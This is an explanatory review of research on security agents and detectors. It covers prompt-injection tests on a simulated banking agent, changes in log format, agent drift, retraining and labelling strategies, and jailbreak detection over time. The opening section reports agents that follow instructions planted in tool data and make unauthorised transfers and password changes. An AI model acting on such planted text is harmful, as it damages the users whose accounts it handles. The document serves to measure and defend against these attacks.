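The bank came from AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data that an agent's tools return. Before running any model, Li and Zhu checked the benchmark's 16 automatic graders and found four faulty, including one that accepted every answer. They repaired three and dropped the fourth, which left 15 kinds of task. The three methods learned from the same records of 22 attack-free runs, and the researchers kept the test tasks sealed until learning ended. They repeated the whole process three times. Each agent faced 135 test runs without an attack and 405 with one, although the SkillOpt results leave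 out five attacked runs that the model provider blocked. The agents had no added defence against planted instructions.

To measure harm, Li and Zhu compared the account's final state with the state a correct solution would have produced. Unauthorised changes include transfers, altered payments and changed passwords, whether or not the attacker had asked for them.

| Agent | Success on harmless tasks | Contact with attacker's text | Attack success after contact | Attack success overall | Unauthorised account changes |
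|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 74.1% | 82.0% | 60.5% | 49.6% | 58.3% |
| SkillOpt | 83.7% | 94.3% | 56.2% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| ReasoningBank | 85.9% | 80.2% | 59.1% | 47.4% | 59.5% |
| AWM, original format | 31.9% | 29.9% | 65.3% | 19.5% | 21.7% |
| AWM, corrected format | 75.6% | 90.9% | 63.3% | 57.5% | 71.4% |

The skill document that SkillOpt learned told the agent to look at past transactions and referenced files before acting. This helped with ordinary tasks but also made the agent more exposed, because attackers had planted instructions in the same places. The share of attacked runs in which the agent read any data containing these instructions rose from 86.7% to 97.0%.

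No attack succeeded unless the agent had seen the attacker's text, so overall attack success is the contact rate (how often the agent saw that text) multiplied by the success rate after contact. This gives 0.820 × 0.605 = 0.496 for the baseline and 0.943 × 0.562 = 0.530 for SkillOpt. With SkillOpt, the agent became slightly harder to fool once it saw an attack, but it saw more attacks. If contact had stayed at 0.820, attack success would have fallen to 0.461.

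An audit that measured only attack success could have missed the unauthorised changes, which rose by 10.2 percentage points, three times as much as attack success did. The SkillOpt agent altered the account without achieving the attacker's goal in 62 runs, compared with 35 for the baseline. Usefulness, contact and unauthorised changes rose in all three repetitions, while attack success rose in two and fell by 7.4 points in the third.

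SkillOpt did better on harmless tasks on average, fixing 23 test cases that the baseline had failed, but it also broke 10 that the baseline had solved. Some of these differences are noise, since repeated runs of the baseline gave different results in 10 of 135 comparisons. ReasoningBank improved even more on harmless tasks without increasing contact or attack success, so an agent can become more useful without greater exposure.

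AWM in its original format looks like the safest agent in the table because it usually did nothing. Its saved workflows contained tags from another system, in which agents write their actions as text. The banking agent copied that style instead of calling its tools, and in 380 of 540 runs it called no tool. When it did see an attack, it was the easiest agent to fool. After Li and Zhu removed only the tags, its success on harmless tasks recovered to 75.6%, and it had the highest rates of attack success and unauthorised changes of the five agents. A low attack success rate is therefore evidence of safety only if the agent is still completing its normal tasks.

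These results cover one model, one simulated bank and one round of learning. Li and Zhu tried the SkillOpt documents on a second model, but that model saw the attacker's text in every attacked run even without the documents, so the test could not show an increase. Much of SkillOpt's gain in usefulness depends on the repaired graders. On the 12 kinds of task whose graders needed no repair, the gain shrinks from 9.6 to 2.8 points, while unauthorised changes still rise by 7.5 points.

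### Moving a defender to another environment

A security agent can also fail because its surroundings change. *ARENA*, published in June 2026, proposes measuring this with four separate parts: the attack, the environment, the software that runs the agent, and a checker for the organisation's rules. An evaluator changes one part, holds the others fixed and classifies any failure, such as producing an invalid report, blaming the wrong program, reading more data than the agent's budget allows or breaking a rule. The proposal also covers live networks, containment times and mobile radio networks.

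The experiment was much smaller and used one synthetic ransomware intrusion with 11 events: five malicious, three unrelated, and three legitimate but similar to the attack. Two rule-based agents received the same events in three log formats. The Elastic and Splunk formats keep a program and its network connection in one record. The third format, osquery, puts them in separate rows that share an identifier.

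Both agents detected all five malicious events in every format, with three false alarms each time. But with osquery, one agent linked only three of the five to the right program or machine, so its "grounded recall" fell from 1.00 to 0.60. The other agent joined the separate rows and kept its grounded recall at 1.00. An agent that stops programs or isolates machines needs that link to choose the right target, but the detection rate doesn't measure it.

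The researchers also tested Claude Opus 4.8 once in each format. It detected all five malicious events with Elastic and Splunk but only one with osquery. One run per format is not enough to generalize about the model, but the results show that a format change can affect detection as well.

*ARENA* therefore shows that a new log format can remove an agent's ability, and that its method can find the reason. It does not show how well a defender transfers to a different network. The researchers specified the radio-network trial but did not run it, and they tested the rule checker on only three short sequences. They did not measure containment or how long it takes.

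Other researchers have changed the network itself in simulation. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) tested trained agents on networks with different numbers of machines. Some designs could not run without retraining, and a larger network affected some of the others more than it affected the paper's own design. Dudman (2025), in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, used one agent to defend several simulated network segments that differed in size and layout, and reports better defence with more efficient use of actions. The alternative is to retrain the agent for each network, but a retrained agent may forget how to protect the previous network, a problem that a later section covers.

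### Does long use make agents worse?

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) argues that groups of cooperating agents gradually get worse as they work, even if nobody changes them. It reports that task success falls from 87.3% to 50.6%, a relative drop of 42%, but this is a projection from 847 simulated workflows, not a measurement of deployed agents. The simulation models the behaviour of GPT-4 and Claude systems, and its parameters also determine which answers count as correct. The small p-values show only that the simulated groups differ, since simulating more workflows can shrink a p-value.

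The comparison is also partly circular. Rath sorts workflows with a stability index that combines 12 measures, including new kinds of error and how often people have to intervene. Workflows below 0.70 count as "drifted" and those above 0.85 as "stable". The paper reports that the drifted group makes more errors and needs more human intervention, but this is partly because of how the index sorted them. Leaving out the workflows between 0.70 and 0.85 widens the difference further. The limitations section confusingly describes data from financial services and observation windows of up to 18 months, as if the study had followed real systems.

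An agent's behaviour may plausibly drift as it works, because its earlier outputs fill its memory and influence what it does next. *ContextEcho* (2026) found changes in behaviour in real, long coding sessions, but it measured the style of the agent's behaviour instead of its task success. Its main comparison relies on one session, with two others as a check. A long history made models break formatting rules in ordinary chat but improved their tool calls on the same task, because they still had the relevant context. In security research, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for threats that build up over several sessions.

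To measure ageing in the field, researchers would have to follow deployed agents for months and record every component change. Without that record, they could have mistaken the three changes to Claude Code for ageing. At regular intervals, they would copy the agent with its accumulated memory and give the same unseen tasks to the copy and to a fresh agent with the same components but no history. Any consistent difference between the two would come from the history. Testing a copy also keeps the test tasks out of the working agent's memory.

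The people judging each result should not know which copy produced it, and they should use criteria separate from any stability index. The researchers should report every agent they followed, including those with middling scores. For a security agent, the tasks should include quiet periods as well as attacks, and the results should show how many healthy machines the agent isolated as well as how many attacks it contained.

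## Deciding when to retrain

In the agent example above, most of the extra mistakes came from a prompt change and a new log format, and retraining would have fixed neither. Retraining also costs money and can break what used to work. The operator should therefore find the cause first, then choose the smallest response that deals with it.

### Matching the response to the cause

| What the evidence shows | Smallest adequate response |
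|---|---|
| A data field is empty, or a new log format has changed its meaning | Repair the feed and rerun the affected events |
| Attacks are rarer, but both error rates are the same | Leave the model alone |
| The model still ranks attacks above harmless events, but too many fall below the threshold | Reset the threshold |
| The organisation has changed what it permits | Change the policy setting |
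| The model misses new attacks that its inputs could distinguish from harmless events | Retrain on labelled examples |
| The inputs don't distinguish the new attacks from harmless events | Add an input, then retrain |
| An old pattern has returned | Switch to a stored model that handled it |
| An agent's wrong actions cost more than the attacks it stops | Withdraw its authority to act |

The operator can check data feeds and policy changes within hours, but needs audit labels to tell a poor threshold from a model that no longer recognises the attacks. To test whether retraining would help, the operator can then train a copy of the model on half of the missed attacks from the audit and test it on the other half. If the copy still misses most of the attacks in the test half, the system probably needs another input. With only eight missed attacks, as in the earlier audit, the result is a rough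 guide at best.

Some systems skip the diagnosis and try responses in order of effort. *Foundation Model-Driven Agentic AI for 6G* (Ghassemi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach for models that control mobile networks. After a drift alarm, the software recalibrates the statistics that scale the model's inputs. If that fails, it fine-tunes the model on recent data, then swaps in another model, and finally falls back on fixed safety rules. The researchers tested this sequence only in an emulation with artificial drift, where it went as far as swapping the model.

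That order suits a radio controller whose mistakes only slow the network. A security agent can do lasting damage while the software tries the earlier steps, so its operator may need to start with the fallback and limit what the agent can do until someone finds the cause.

### When to withdraw an agent's authority

Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, measured whether automated defenders were worth their disruption. Each defender had two hours to protect a network of 37 virtual machines from an automated attacker. It could shut machines down or cut them off from other parts of the network, at a cost for each action. These are the average costs, in points, against an attacker that took the fastest route to its goal while simulated staff used the network:

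| Defender | Attack damage | Disruption from defence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 |
| Three people | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 |
| Agent trained with false alerts | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 |
| Simple rules | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 |
| Agent trained without false alerts | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 |

The better agent prevented 1,228 points of damage but caused 4,157 points of disruption. Attack damage would have to count about 3.4 times as much for that agent to be worth running.

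Against an attacker that explored more of the network, a defender that did nothing lost 10,875 points and the same agent lost 8,597, though its results varied widely. The two people who faced this attacker lost an average of only 2,875. An operator can make the same comparison using audited incidents and the organisation's own costs. If the agent does worse in that comparison, it can keep raising alerts while a person approves each action.

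### Schedules, alarms and error limits

When retraining is the right response, the operator has to decide what triggers it. A fixed schedule is easy to plan and works even when the drift monitor has missed a change, but it produces unnecessary updates and responds late to sudden changes. An update also won't help the agent catch the kinds of attacks it has been missing unless somebody has found and labelled some of them.

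Drift alarms need no labels and can go off within hours, but they react to any change in the data, whether or not detection has worsened. Retraining when audited error passes a set limit ties the decision to actual harm. However, the labels arrive late, as Kalný and colleagues note, and the error estimates are noisy when attacks are rare.

In the earlier audit, about 80 missed attacks a month scored just below the threshold, and analysts labelled a tenth of the events in that range. Suppose the operator investigates whenever the monthly estimate exceeds 120, which means analysts have found at least 13 missed attacks in their sample. If the true number stayed at 80, chance alone would trigger an investigation in about 6% of months. If it doubled to 160, the audit would trigger an investigation in about 81% of months and would miss the change two months in a row only about 4% of the time. A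 lower limit would catch smaller changes but cause more false alarms.

The operator can combine all three. The schedule sets the longest time between updates, a drift alarm brings the next audit forward, and an audit result above the limit justifies an early update if the diagnosis suggests that the model is the cause.

### Four hundred experiments on Android malware

Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues compared scheduled retraining with retraining triggered by drift alarms in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, published in August 2026. They used 23,190 samples from five Android malware families: Airpush, SMSReg, Malap, Boxer and Agent. Each classifier had to distinguish one family, whose samples arrived in date order, from a second family. They tested four types of classifier on each of the 20 ordered pairs of families.

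They divided the first family's samples into batches of 50, with 30 for training and 20 for testing, and compared three approaches:

- Static: train once on the first batch (80 experiments).
- Periodic: train a new model on every batch (80 experiments).
- Drift-triggered: train a new model only after an alarm from one of the three label-free detectors described earlier (240 experiments).

The table gives average results for a neural network, the most accurate classifier under periodic retraining. Each detector used a setting midway between the highest accuracy and the greatest saving.

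| Approach | Accuracy | Errors per 1,000 | Retraining saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 82.5% | 175 | All |
| Periodic | 96.7% | 33 | None |
| One-class support vector machine | 94.9% | 51 | Over 65% |
| Clustering | 94.8% | 52 | Over 58% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 93.8% | 62 | Over 69% |

The one-class support vector machine also had the best average accuracy across all four classifiers. It ran much faster than the other two detectors because the software refits it only after an alarm.

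Drift-triggered retraining was far better than no retraining, and its accuracy was within three percentage points of periodic retraining. But even with the best detector, the classifier made about 54% more errors than it did with periodic retraining. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm an error does compared with how much work an update takes.

The experiments also did not compare alarm-triggered retraining with a fixed schedule, a comparison an operator would need. Retraining after every third batch would save about two-thirds of the work without any detector. The results therefore do not show that retraining on alarms is better timed than retraining at regular intervals.

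Several features of the design limit what the results say about a live detector:

- No classifier had to separate malware from harmless apps.
- Only one family changed over time. The same 20 samples from the other family made up half of every test. If the static model classified all of those correctly, it was right on only 65% of the changing family.
- Each model learned from just 60 samples, 30 from each family, and discarded earlier batches. A batch of 50 also makes each measurement noisy.
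- The data end in 2020.
- Correct labels were available immediately after each alarm.

The researchers also tuned the classifiers and detectors on the test data. They call the results an upper bound and argue that the comparison is fair because they tuned every approach similarly. But the comparison still favours frequent retraining, because the periodic approach used a model tuned on each batch's own test samples, while the static approach used one tuned only on the first batch. Some of the gap between them may therefore come from tuning.

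Berruz Chungata and colleagues conclude that operators could easily automate the whole process. The results support using these detectors to decide when to investigate, but are weak evidence for letting an alarm start retraining on live traffic.

### How often to retrain

*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) weighs the cost of retraining against the cost of keeping a stale model. A simple version of this comparison needs only two figures. R is the full cost of an update, including labels, computing and testing, and g is how much the monthly cost of missed attacks grows each month after an update.

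Suppose a detector faces 1,000 attacks a month, its false negative rate rises by one percentage point a month, and each missed attack costs $1,000. It then misses ten more attacks each month than the month before, so g is $10,000.

After t months, misses cost gt dollars a month more than they did just after the update. Over an interval of T months, this adds up to gT²/2. Adding the cost of one update and dividing by T gives the average monthly cost:

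C(T) = R/T + gT/2

A longer interval spreads the cost of the update over more months but allows more misses. The minimum is where the slope, −R/T² + g/2, equals zero:

T = √(2R/g)

With R = $20,000 and g = $10,000, the best interval is √4, or two months.

| Months between updates | Retraining, per month | Extra misses, per month | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,000 | $5,000 | $25,000 |
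| 2 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 3 | $6,667 | $15,000 | $21,667 |
| 6 | $3,333 | $30,000 | $33,333 |
| 12 | $1,667 | $60,000 | $61,667 |

The estimates don't have to be very precise. If g were really $2,500, the best interval would be four months, at a cost of $10,000 a month, and an operator who kept retraining every two months would pay $12,500 a month.

If the newest labels are a month old when an update goes live, the model starts a month out of date, which adds g, or $10,000, to the average monthly cost. The best retraining interval is still two months, because the delay adds the same amount at any interval. In this example, the operator can avoid the extra cost only by getting labels sooner, not by retraining more often.

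The cost of a missed attack is the least certain input, because one serious intrusion can cost more than thousands of minor ones. The operator may need separate calculations for different types of attack, and should also include any increase in false alarms.

### Alarms that ignore cost

A drift alarm does not account for R or g. In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) measured the consequences of this omission on seven datasets, including electricity prices, flight delays and wildlife photographs. None of the datasets contained malware or network attacks.

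They express the cost of retraining as a ratio, α. The numerator is the cost of one update, and the denominator is what it would cost to get every prediction in one period wrong. Here are the average results for predicting whether electricity prices would rise or fall:

| Method | Updates, α = 0.9 | Total cost, α = 0.9 | Updates, α = 0.1 | Total cost, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift alarm (ADWIN, 5% level) | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
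| Fixed interval, chosen from past data | 1.0 | 3.34 | 1.0 | 2.54 |
| Forecast of future errors | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Best schedule in hindsight | 0.0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

The alarm led to one update per run in both cases, which was too many when retraining was expensive and too few when it was cheap. Changing the alarm's significance level changes the number of updates, but the operator cannot know in advance which level suits a given retraining cost.

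The forecasting method fits a simple regression to the error rates of past models on past data, then uses it to predict the errors of both the current model and possible replacements. It retrains if a cautious estimate of the total cost (the 95th percentile) is lower with an update than without one. It had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets, though sometimes by very little. It needs labelled data from several past periods, which a security team may not have, and it cannot forecast an attack unlike anything in those records.

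### When drift is sudden

The square-root formula assumes that losses grow steadily. Suppose instead that two weeks after an update, attackers adopt a method the detector cannot recognise, which costs $50,000 a month from the first day. If the team waits for the next scheduled update, six weeks away, the attacks will cost $75,000. If it finds the problem and releases an extra update within two weeks, the attacks will cost $25,000 and the update $20,000, a total of $45,000. A hand-written rule may limit the damage while analysts label enough examples to retrain the detector.

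A shorter schedule would reduce the delay, but the operator would also have to retrain in months when little had changed. A predictable schedule also helps attackers, who can wait for an update and then act with two months left before the next one. Past growth in missed detections gives little warning of a sudden increase, as the uneven decline in performance on LAMDA's Android data showed.

Even timely retraining may not help for long. *Contrastive Adversarial Agents for Intentional Drift Induction in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Rivas and Piplai, 2026) reports that, in simulation, retraining restored a classifier's accuracy, but the accuracy collapsed when an attacker with a different method arrived.

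### Choosing an update method

Different update methods also address different problems. In *REPLICANT* (2026), updating malware detectors on newly labelled samples helped against ageing but did little against deliberate evasion. Training on evasive samples helped against evasion but did little against ageing. Combining the two methods handled both.

The kind of drift also varies between datasets. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) found that in one dataset the share of malware fluctuated from batch to batch, with an abrupt break between 2017 and 2018. In another dataset, the features became more or less active over time. Research summarised by the Royal Academy of Engineering concludes that no update strategy is reliable everywhere, and proposes choosing one based on observable signs of the shift.

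Rivas, Saika and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Under Fire*, trained a controller to make that choice for a network intrusion detector. An automated attacker altered malicious packets to avoid detection, and the controller responded with one or more of four methods:

- Online learning updates the detector on a small random sample of labelled packets.
- Active learning asks for labels on the packets the detector is least sure about.
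- Continual learning combines typical and uncertain packets to preserve earlier knowledge.
- Self-labelling treats the detector's own confident predictions as correct.

The controller saw the detector's accuracy and error rates, along with several measures of how far new traffic differed from old. It received a reward of 10 if accuracy passed a set threshold. Otherwise, the reward was

50 × (change in accuracy) − 10 × (share of training data used)

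An update that used 2% of the data and raised accuracy by five percentage points would receive a reward of 50 × 0.05 − 10 × 0.02 = 2.3. During training, the average reward was 0.22 for active learning, 0.15 for online learning, −1.47 for continual learning and −4.66 for self-labelling. The controller used self-labelling less as training went on. The main purpose of continual learning is to keep the detector catching older attacks, but the reward did not measure this.

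The detector's accuracy on new data started at 62% to 65% and rose to 87% to 92%, depending on how the researchers trained the controller. Hiding the accuracy and error rates from the controller lowered the result by only 1 to 5 points, compared with 7 to 17 points for hiding the traffic measures. This suggests that signals available without labels can help choose a method, although training the controller still required labels to calculate its rewards.

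Results were less impressive when the attacker could respond to the update. The ranges below cover three versions of the attacker:

| Dataset and measure | Original detector | Original, under attack | Updated detector | Updated, under renewed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS 2017, accuracy | 96–98% | 64–69% | 92–96% | 76–78% |
| ACI-IoT 2023, balanced accuracy | 93–98% | 68–70% | 80–86% | 66–68% |

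On CIC-IDS, the updates made the detector harder to evade but slightly lowered its accuracy before the renewed attack. On ACI-IoT, which contains traffic from household devices, they lowered accuracy before the attack and did not improve results during it.

Rivas and colleagues recommend that organisations short of time update the detector on a small random sample, and report that as few as 20 packets can be enough. Active learning earned slightly more on average, but it can find too few uncertain packets when the detector is overconfident. The paper doesn't compare the controller with a fixed rule that always uses random samples, so it doesn't show whether the controller is worth the added complexity. An operator could start with random samples and change method only when an audit points to a specific cause.

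### Why agents cost more to retrain

A malware classifier learns from a file of labelled examples, but many autonomous defenders use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* says this takes thousands to millions of practice rounds, each starting from a network restored to a known state. Nobody can do that on a working network, so developers build simulators.

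Nyberg and colleagues trained their agents on two million simulated steps. On their test network, where the agents could act every 30 seconds, that many steps would have taken 694 days, not counting the time to restore the machines. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports training for ten million steps (100,000 rounds of 100), with the simulator limiting training speed.

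Small changes can make this training necessary again. Many designs have a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so adding a machine or a new defensive action means training again from scratch. In the same study, changing the order in which the software listed the machines made one agent perform almost as badly as choosing actions at random. Another agent's score became about 20 times worse when the attacker skipped half of its turns.

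Agents that represent the network as a graph can avoid some of this retraining because they apply the same learned rules to each machine and its connections. Removing machines had no significant effect on the agents that Nyberg and colleagues tested, but only three machines were candidates for removal, and none was on the focused attacker's route. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* suggests that adjustable weights for confidentiality, integrity and availability could let operators adapt an agent to new organisational priorities without retraining it.

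These alternatives matter because expensive retraining raises the average cost even at the best interval. Under the cost model, if an agent costs $320,000 to retrain, 16 times as much as the detector above, and its losses grow at the same $10,000 a month, the best retraining interval is eight months instead of two, and the average cost is $80,000 a month instead of $20,000.

The price of retraining also includes updating the simulator, because an agent retrained in an outdated one learns to defend a network that no longer exists. Developers must add each new machine, log format and action to the simulator, and often to an emulated network for testing. Simulated alert errors also affect how well the agent performs. Nyberg and colleagues trained one agent with no alert errors and another with false alerts and missed alerts at a rate of 1% each. On the test network with simulated staff, the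 measured false alert rate was 3.3%. Training with the errors reduced the total penalty against the focused attacker from 13,205 points to 5,812. An operator should therefore update the simulator with audited error rates before retraining the agent.

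## Getting labels for retraining

Retraining needs recent examples with correct labels, and people can supply only a few. McFadden and colleagues cite earlier estimates that up to 10,000 apps a day reach the Google Play store, while an average company can review about 80 samples a day. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) explains that labelling new malware requires either an expert to reverse-engineer it or a slow run in an isolated environment.

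An operator can have people label a few well-chosen cases (active learning), retrain the model on its own predictions (self-labelling), or adapt it without any labels.

| Method | Cost | Drift it can follow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | Analysts' time, and a delay while they work | Gradual or sudden, including a new policy | Analysts never see the attacks that the selection rule passes over |
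| Self-labelling | Computing, plus labels for the first model | Gradual change in known attacks | The model learns its own mistakes |
| Adaptation without labels | Computing | Change in what the inputs look like | The model cannot learn a new right answer |

### Choosing cases for people to label

*Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023) describes active learning as a loop:

1. The classifier predicts a label for each new app.
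2. The software calculates how uncertain each prediction is.
3. An analyst labels the most uncertain apps as harmless or malicious and names the malware family.
4. The software adds these apps to the training set and updates the classifier.

The simplest rule picks the cases whose attack probability is closest to 0.5. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* compared this rule with several others on Android apps and on 1.5 million Windows files. The table gives average F1 scores on the Windows files for a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees), with false positives fixed at 1%. The BADGE rule estimates how each file would change the model, then picks files whose effects are large and differ from one another.

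| Files chosen for labelling | 1% labelled | 10% labelled |
|---|---|---|
| None (no retraining) | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| Random files | 76.7 | 86.5 |
| Most uncertain files | 68.3 | 90.4 |
| BADGE | 78.3 | 90.3 |
| All files | 91.4 | 91.4 |

Labelling 10% of the files worked almost as well as labelling them all. But 10% of an average month is roughly 6,000 files, or 75 days of work at 80 files a day. When only 1% were labelled, choosing the most uncertain files worked much worse than choosing at random, since a small batch of uncertain files can be mostly outliers or mostly one class. On the Android apps, a linear classifier retrained on a random 1% did slightly worse than one that was never retrained (78.5 against 80.0), while choosing files with BADGE raised the score to 82.9. A team that can label only a few files should therefore choose varied cases as well as uncertain ones.

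The number of labels can also change from month to month. *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (2026) sets it with a simple formula:

labels this period = maximum budget × (cases flagged as drifted this period / highest number flagged so far)

If the maximum is 400 labels and the worst month so far had 600 flagged cases, a month with 300 would get 200 labels. In the paper's test on network traffic, the formula cut labelling by about 17% and lowered F1 only from 0.897 to 0.893. However, it allots the fewest labels when the drift detector misses a change.

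Selecting cases by uncertainty also misses some errors, because a model can be confidently wrong, as the guardrails that Biswas tested were. The operator should reserve part of the labeling budget for random cases and for cases unlike anything in the training data. Once the monthly audit is complete, its labels can also be used for training, but the next audit then needs a fresh sample.

### Learning when to ask for a label

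Most systems train a classifier, then add a rule for choosing uncertain cases. DRMD, an Android malware detector by McFadden and colleagues, learns both together. It classifies each app as harmless or malware, or rejects it. Rejected apps go to an analyst, whose labels can then be used to retrain the detector.

DRMD learns from rewards. At the start of training, it gains 5 points for a correct decision on a malicious app and loses 5 for a wrong one. The rewards and penalties for harmless apps are a tenth as large, because malware makes up about 10% of the data, and they rise for newer apps of both kinds. When DRMD rejects a malicious app, it gains 0.5 points if it would have misclassified the app and loses 50 if it would have been right. These figures leave out an optional fixed penalty for each rejection. DRMD therefore gains by asking for a label only when it is likely to be wrong.

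The researchers tested DRMD on the Transcendent dataset, which contains the apps from 2014 to 2018 that Barbero and colleagues used, and on Hypercube apps from 2021 to 2023. They described each app with either Drebin's features or Ramda, a much smaller set of 379 features. They compared DRMD with the best of three conventional detectors in each setting, using area under time on a scale of 0 to 100. DRMD's score averaged 5.2 points higher when it only classified apps, 14.5 points higher in tests that added rejection, and 10.1 points higher in tests that added both rejection and retraining on new labels.

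Results vary widely around these averages, with standard deviations about as large as the gains. When DRMD chose its own rejections and learned from them, with no fixed penalty, it gained 40 points on Hypercube with Ramda's features but only 4 with Drebin's. The Drebin version was still the better detector, scoring 72 with 53 labels a month, while the Ramda version scored 63 with 888. On the Transcendent dataset with Drebin's features and 400 labels a month, DRMD scored 7 to 11 points below the best conventional detector. The researchers ran each setting only once.

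The workload was also hard to predict. DRMD selected anywhere from 3 to 947 apps a month for labeling, depending on the dataset, features and flat penalty. When it selected very few, it had too little to learn from. McFadden and colleagues solved this by fixing the monthly number and filling any shortfall with the apps DRMD was least certain about. An operator who tries DRMD should do the same, and should first compare it with an ordinary classifier given the same number of labels.

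### Getting more from each label

A handful of new examples can have little effect on a model trained on thousands of old ones. *Revisiting Concept Drift in Windows Malware Detection* (Li, Iyengar and colleagues, 2024, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025) addresses this by training on old and new samples together. The software turns each program into a graph of its possible execution paths, which a neural network summarises. One part of the system learns to classify programs from these summaries. Another predicts whether a summary comes from an old or a new sample, and the network learns to make old and new summaries indistinguishable. The classifier then has to rely on features that old and new malware share.

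The researchers collected malware from a public feed between March and September 2024. They trained on samples from March to May, added a few labels from July and tested on August, then repeated the test one month later. With 200 randomly chosen labels a month, their method was about as accurate as conventional models trained on 75% of the test month's malware, which was more than 1,000 samples. Continuing to train an existing model in the ordinary way took 500 labels to reach the same accuracy.

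That level was only 77% to 79% accuracy, on test sets that were almost half malware. The conventional models learned from a single month of data, while the new method also had labelled data from three earlier months. The result is good evidence that old data makes scarce new labels more useful, but a detector this inaccurate would not be ready for deployment. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* calls the method the best available when labels are scarce, and notes that its design did not consider attackers who try to evade it.

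### Ten months of jailbreaks

Self-labelling needs no analysts once the first model is trained. The most encouraging test of it is in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), which uses 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign requests from February to December 2023. The jailbreaks are "universal", meaning that the same text works with many different harmful requests.

The researchers trained a detector, a fine-tuned language model with three billion parameters, on the first month of data. Without updates, its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. They then compared three approaches, setting the false positive rate at 0.1%:

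| Updates after the first month | Jailbreaks missed, whole period |
|---|---|
| None | 4.2% |
| Weekly, with human labels for every prompt | 0.3% |
| Weekly, with the detector's own labels | 0.3% |

Self-labelling performed as well as complete human labelling, and it needed no human labels after the first month. In the last month of data, the self-labelled detector's miss rate was still only 0.3%.

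It worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. Suppose a detector uses a single measurement that ranges from −2 to 2 for harmless prompts and from 8 to 12 for attacks, and sets its boundary at 5, halfway between the two averages. Each week, the attacks' measurements fall by 1. In the first week they lie between 7 and 11, so the detector labels them all correctly, and retraining on those labels moves the boundary to 4.5. By the fifth week the attacks lie between 3 and 7, but the boundary has moved to 3, so the detector has still caught every attack. A fixed boundary at 5 would miss about half of that week's attacks.

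If the attacks had moved from 8–12 to 3–7 in a single week, the detector would have labelled about half of them harmless and then learned from those labels. With a completely new kind of attack, it might label none correctly.

Piet and colleagues also found several ordinary conditions under which self-labelling stopped working. The table shows the share of jailbreaks missed at a 1% false positive rate:

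| Set-up | No updates | Self-labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of starting data, weekly updates | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week of starting data, weekly updates | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| One week of starting data, updates every two months | 2.0% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| One month of starting data, only the most uncertain half of new prompts | 2.0% | 2.2% | not tested |
| A model about a third the size | 6.5% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
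| Only the model's final layer retrained | 3.6% | 4.4% | 0.1% |

The researchers ran most of these variants once, so a difference as small as 2.0% against 2.2% may be chance, but the overall pattern is clear. Self-labelling needs a good starting model and frequent updates, while human labels worked in every set-up where the researchers tried them. Uncertain cases are often the most useful to send to an analyst, but they are the worst for a model to label itself.

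### How self-labelling can teach a model to miss attacks

An average error rate can hide the mistakes that matter most. Suppose a detector receives 1,000 attacks a month. It catches every attack from known families and misses every attack from one new family, which grows as its developers notice that it works:

| Month | Attacks from the new family | Overall miss rate | Attacks in the training set labelled "harmless" |
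|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 4% | 40 |
| 2 | 100 | 10% | 140 |
| 3 | 250 | 25% | 390 |

In the first month, only 4% of the attacks enter the training set with the wrong label, but they include every example of the new family, so retraining teaches the model that this family is harmless. If the 40 errors had been spread evenly over 20 families with 50 attacks each, every family would have had 48 correct labels and two wrong ones, and the model would probably have learned that all 20 families are harmful.

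A fixed detector would also have missed the first 40 attacks, but it might have caught later variants that looked more like known malware. With each update, the self-labelled model gives such files a higher probability of being harmless. Checking its predictions against its own labels won't reveal the problem, because the check will show no misses. When an analyst finds one of these attacks, the operator should also search the stored data for similar cases and correct their labels, because a few correct labels may not outweigh 390 wrong ones.

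New malware families are harder to recognise. *Trident* reports that a decision-tree model trained on Windows files from September 2019 missed 3.6% of the following month's malware from families it had seen in training and 50.3% of the malware from new families. The new families made up only 3.4% of that month's malware, so the average miss rate barely reflected them.

### Testing what a prompt does

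To find new attacks that self-labelling would miss, Piet and colleagues built a separate test called active monitoring. It looks at a prompt's effect on a language model instead of its wording:

1. A moderation tool checks whether the model's response to the prompt was harmful. Only prompts with harmful responses continue.
2. A language model separates the harmful request from the text around it.
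3. The software puts ten other harmful requests into that text, each about a different kind of harm, and sends the results to a small language model.
4. If the responses contain at least five kinds of harm, the software flags the original text as a jailbreak.

The substitution separates jailbreaks from prompts that got a harmful answer for some other reason. A universal jailbreak elicits many kinds of harmful answers, while a long story written to get one kind usually produces only that kind.

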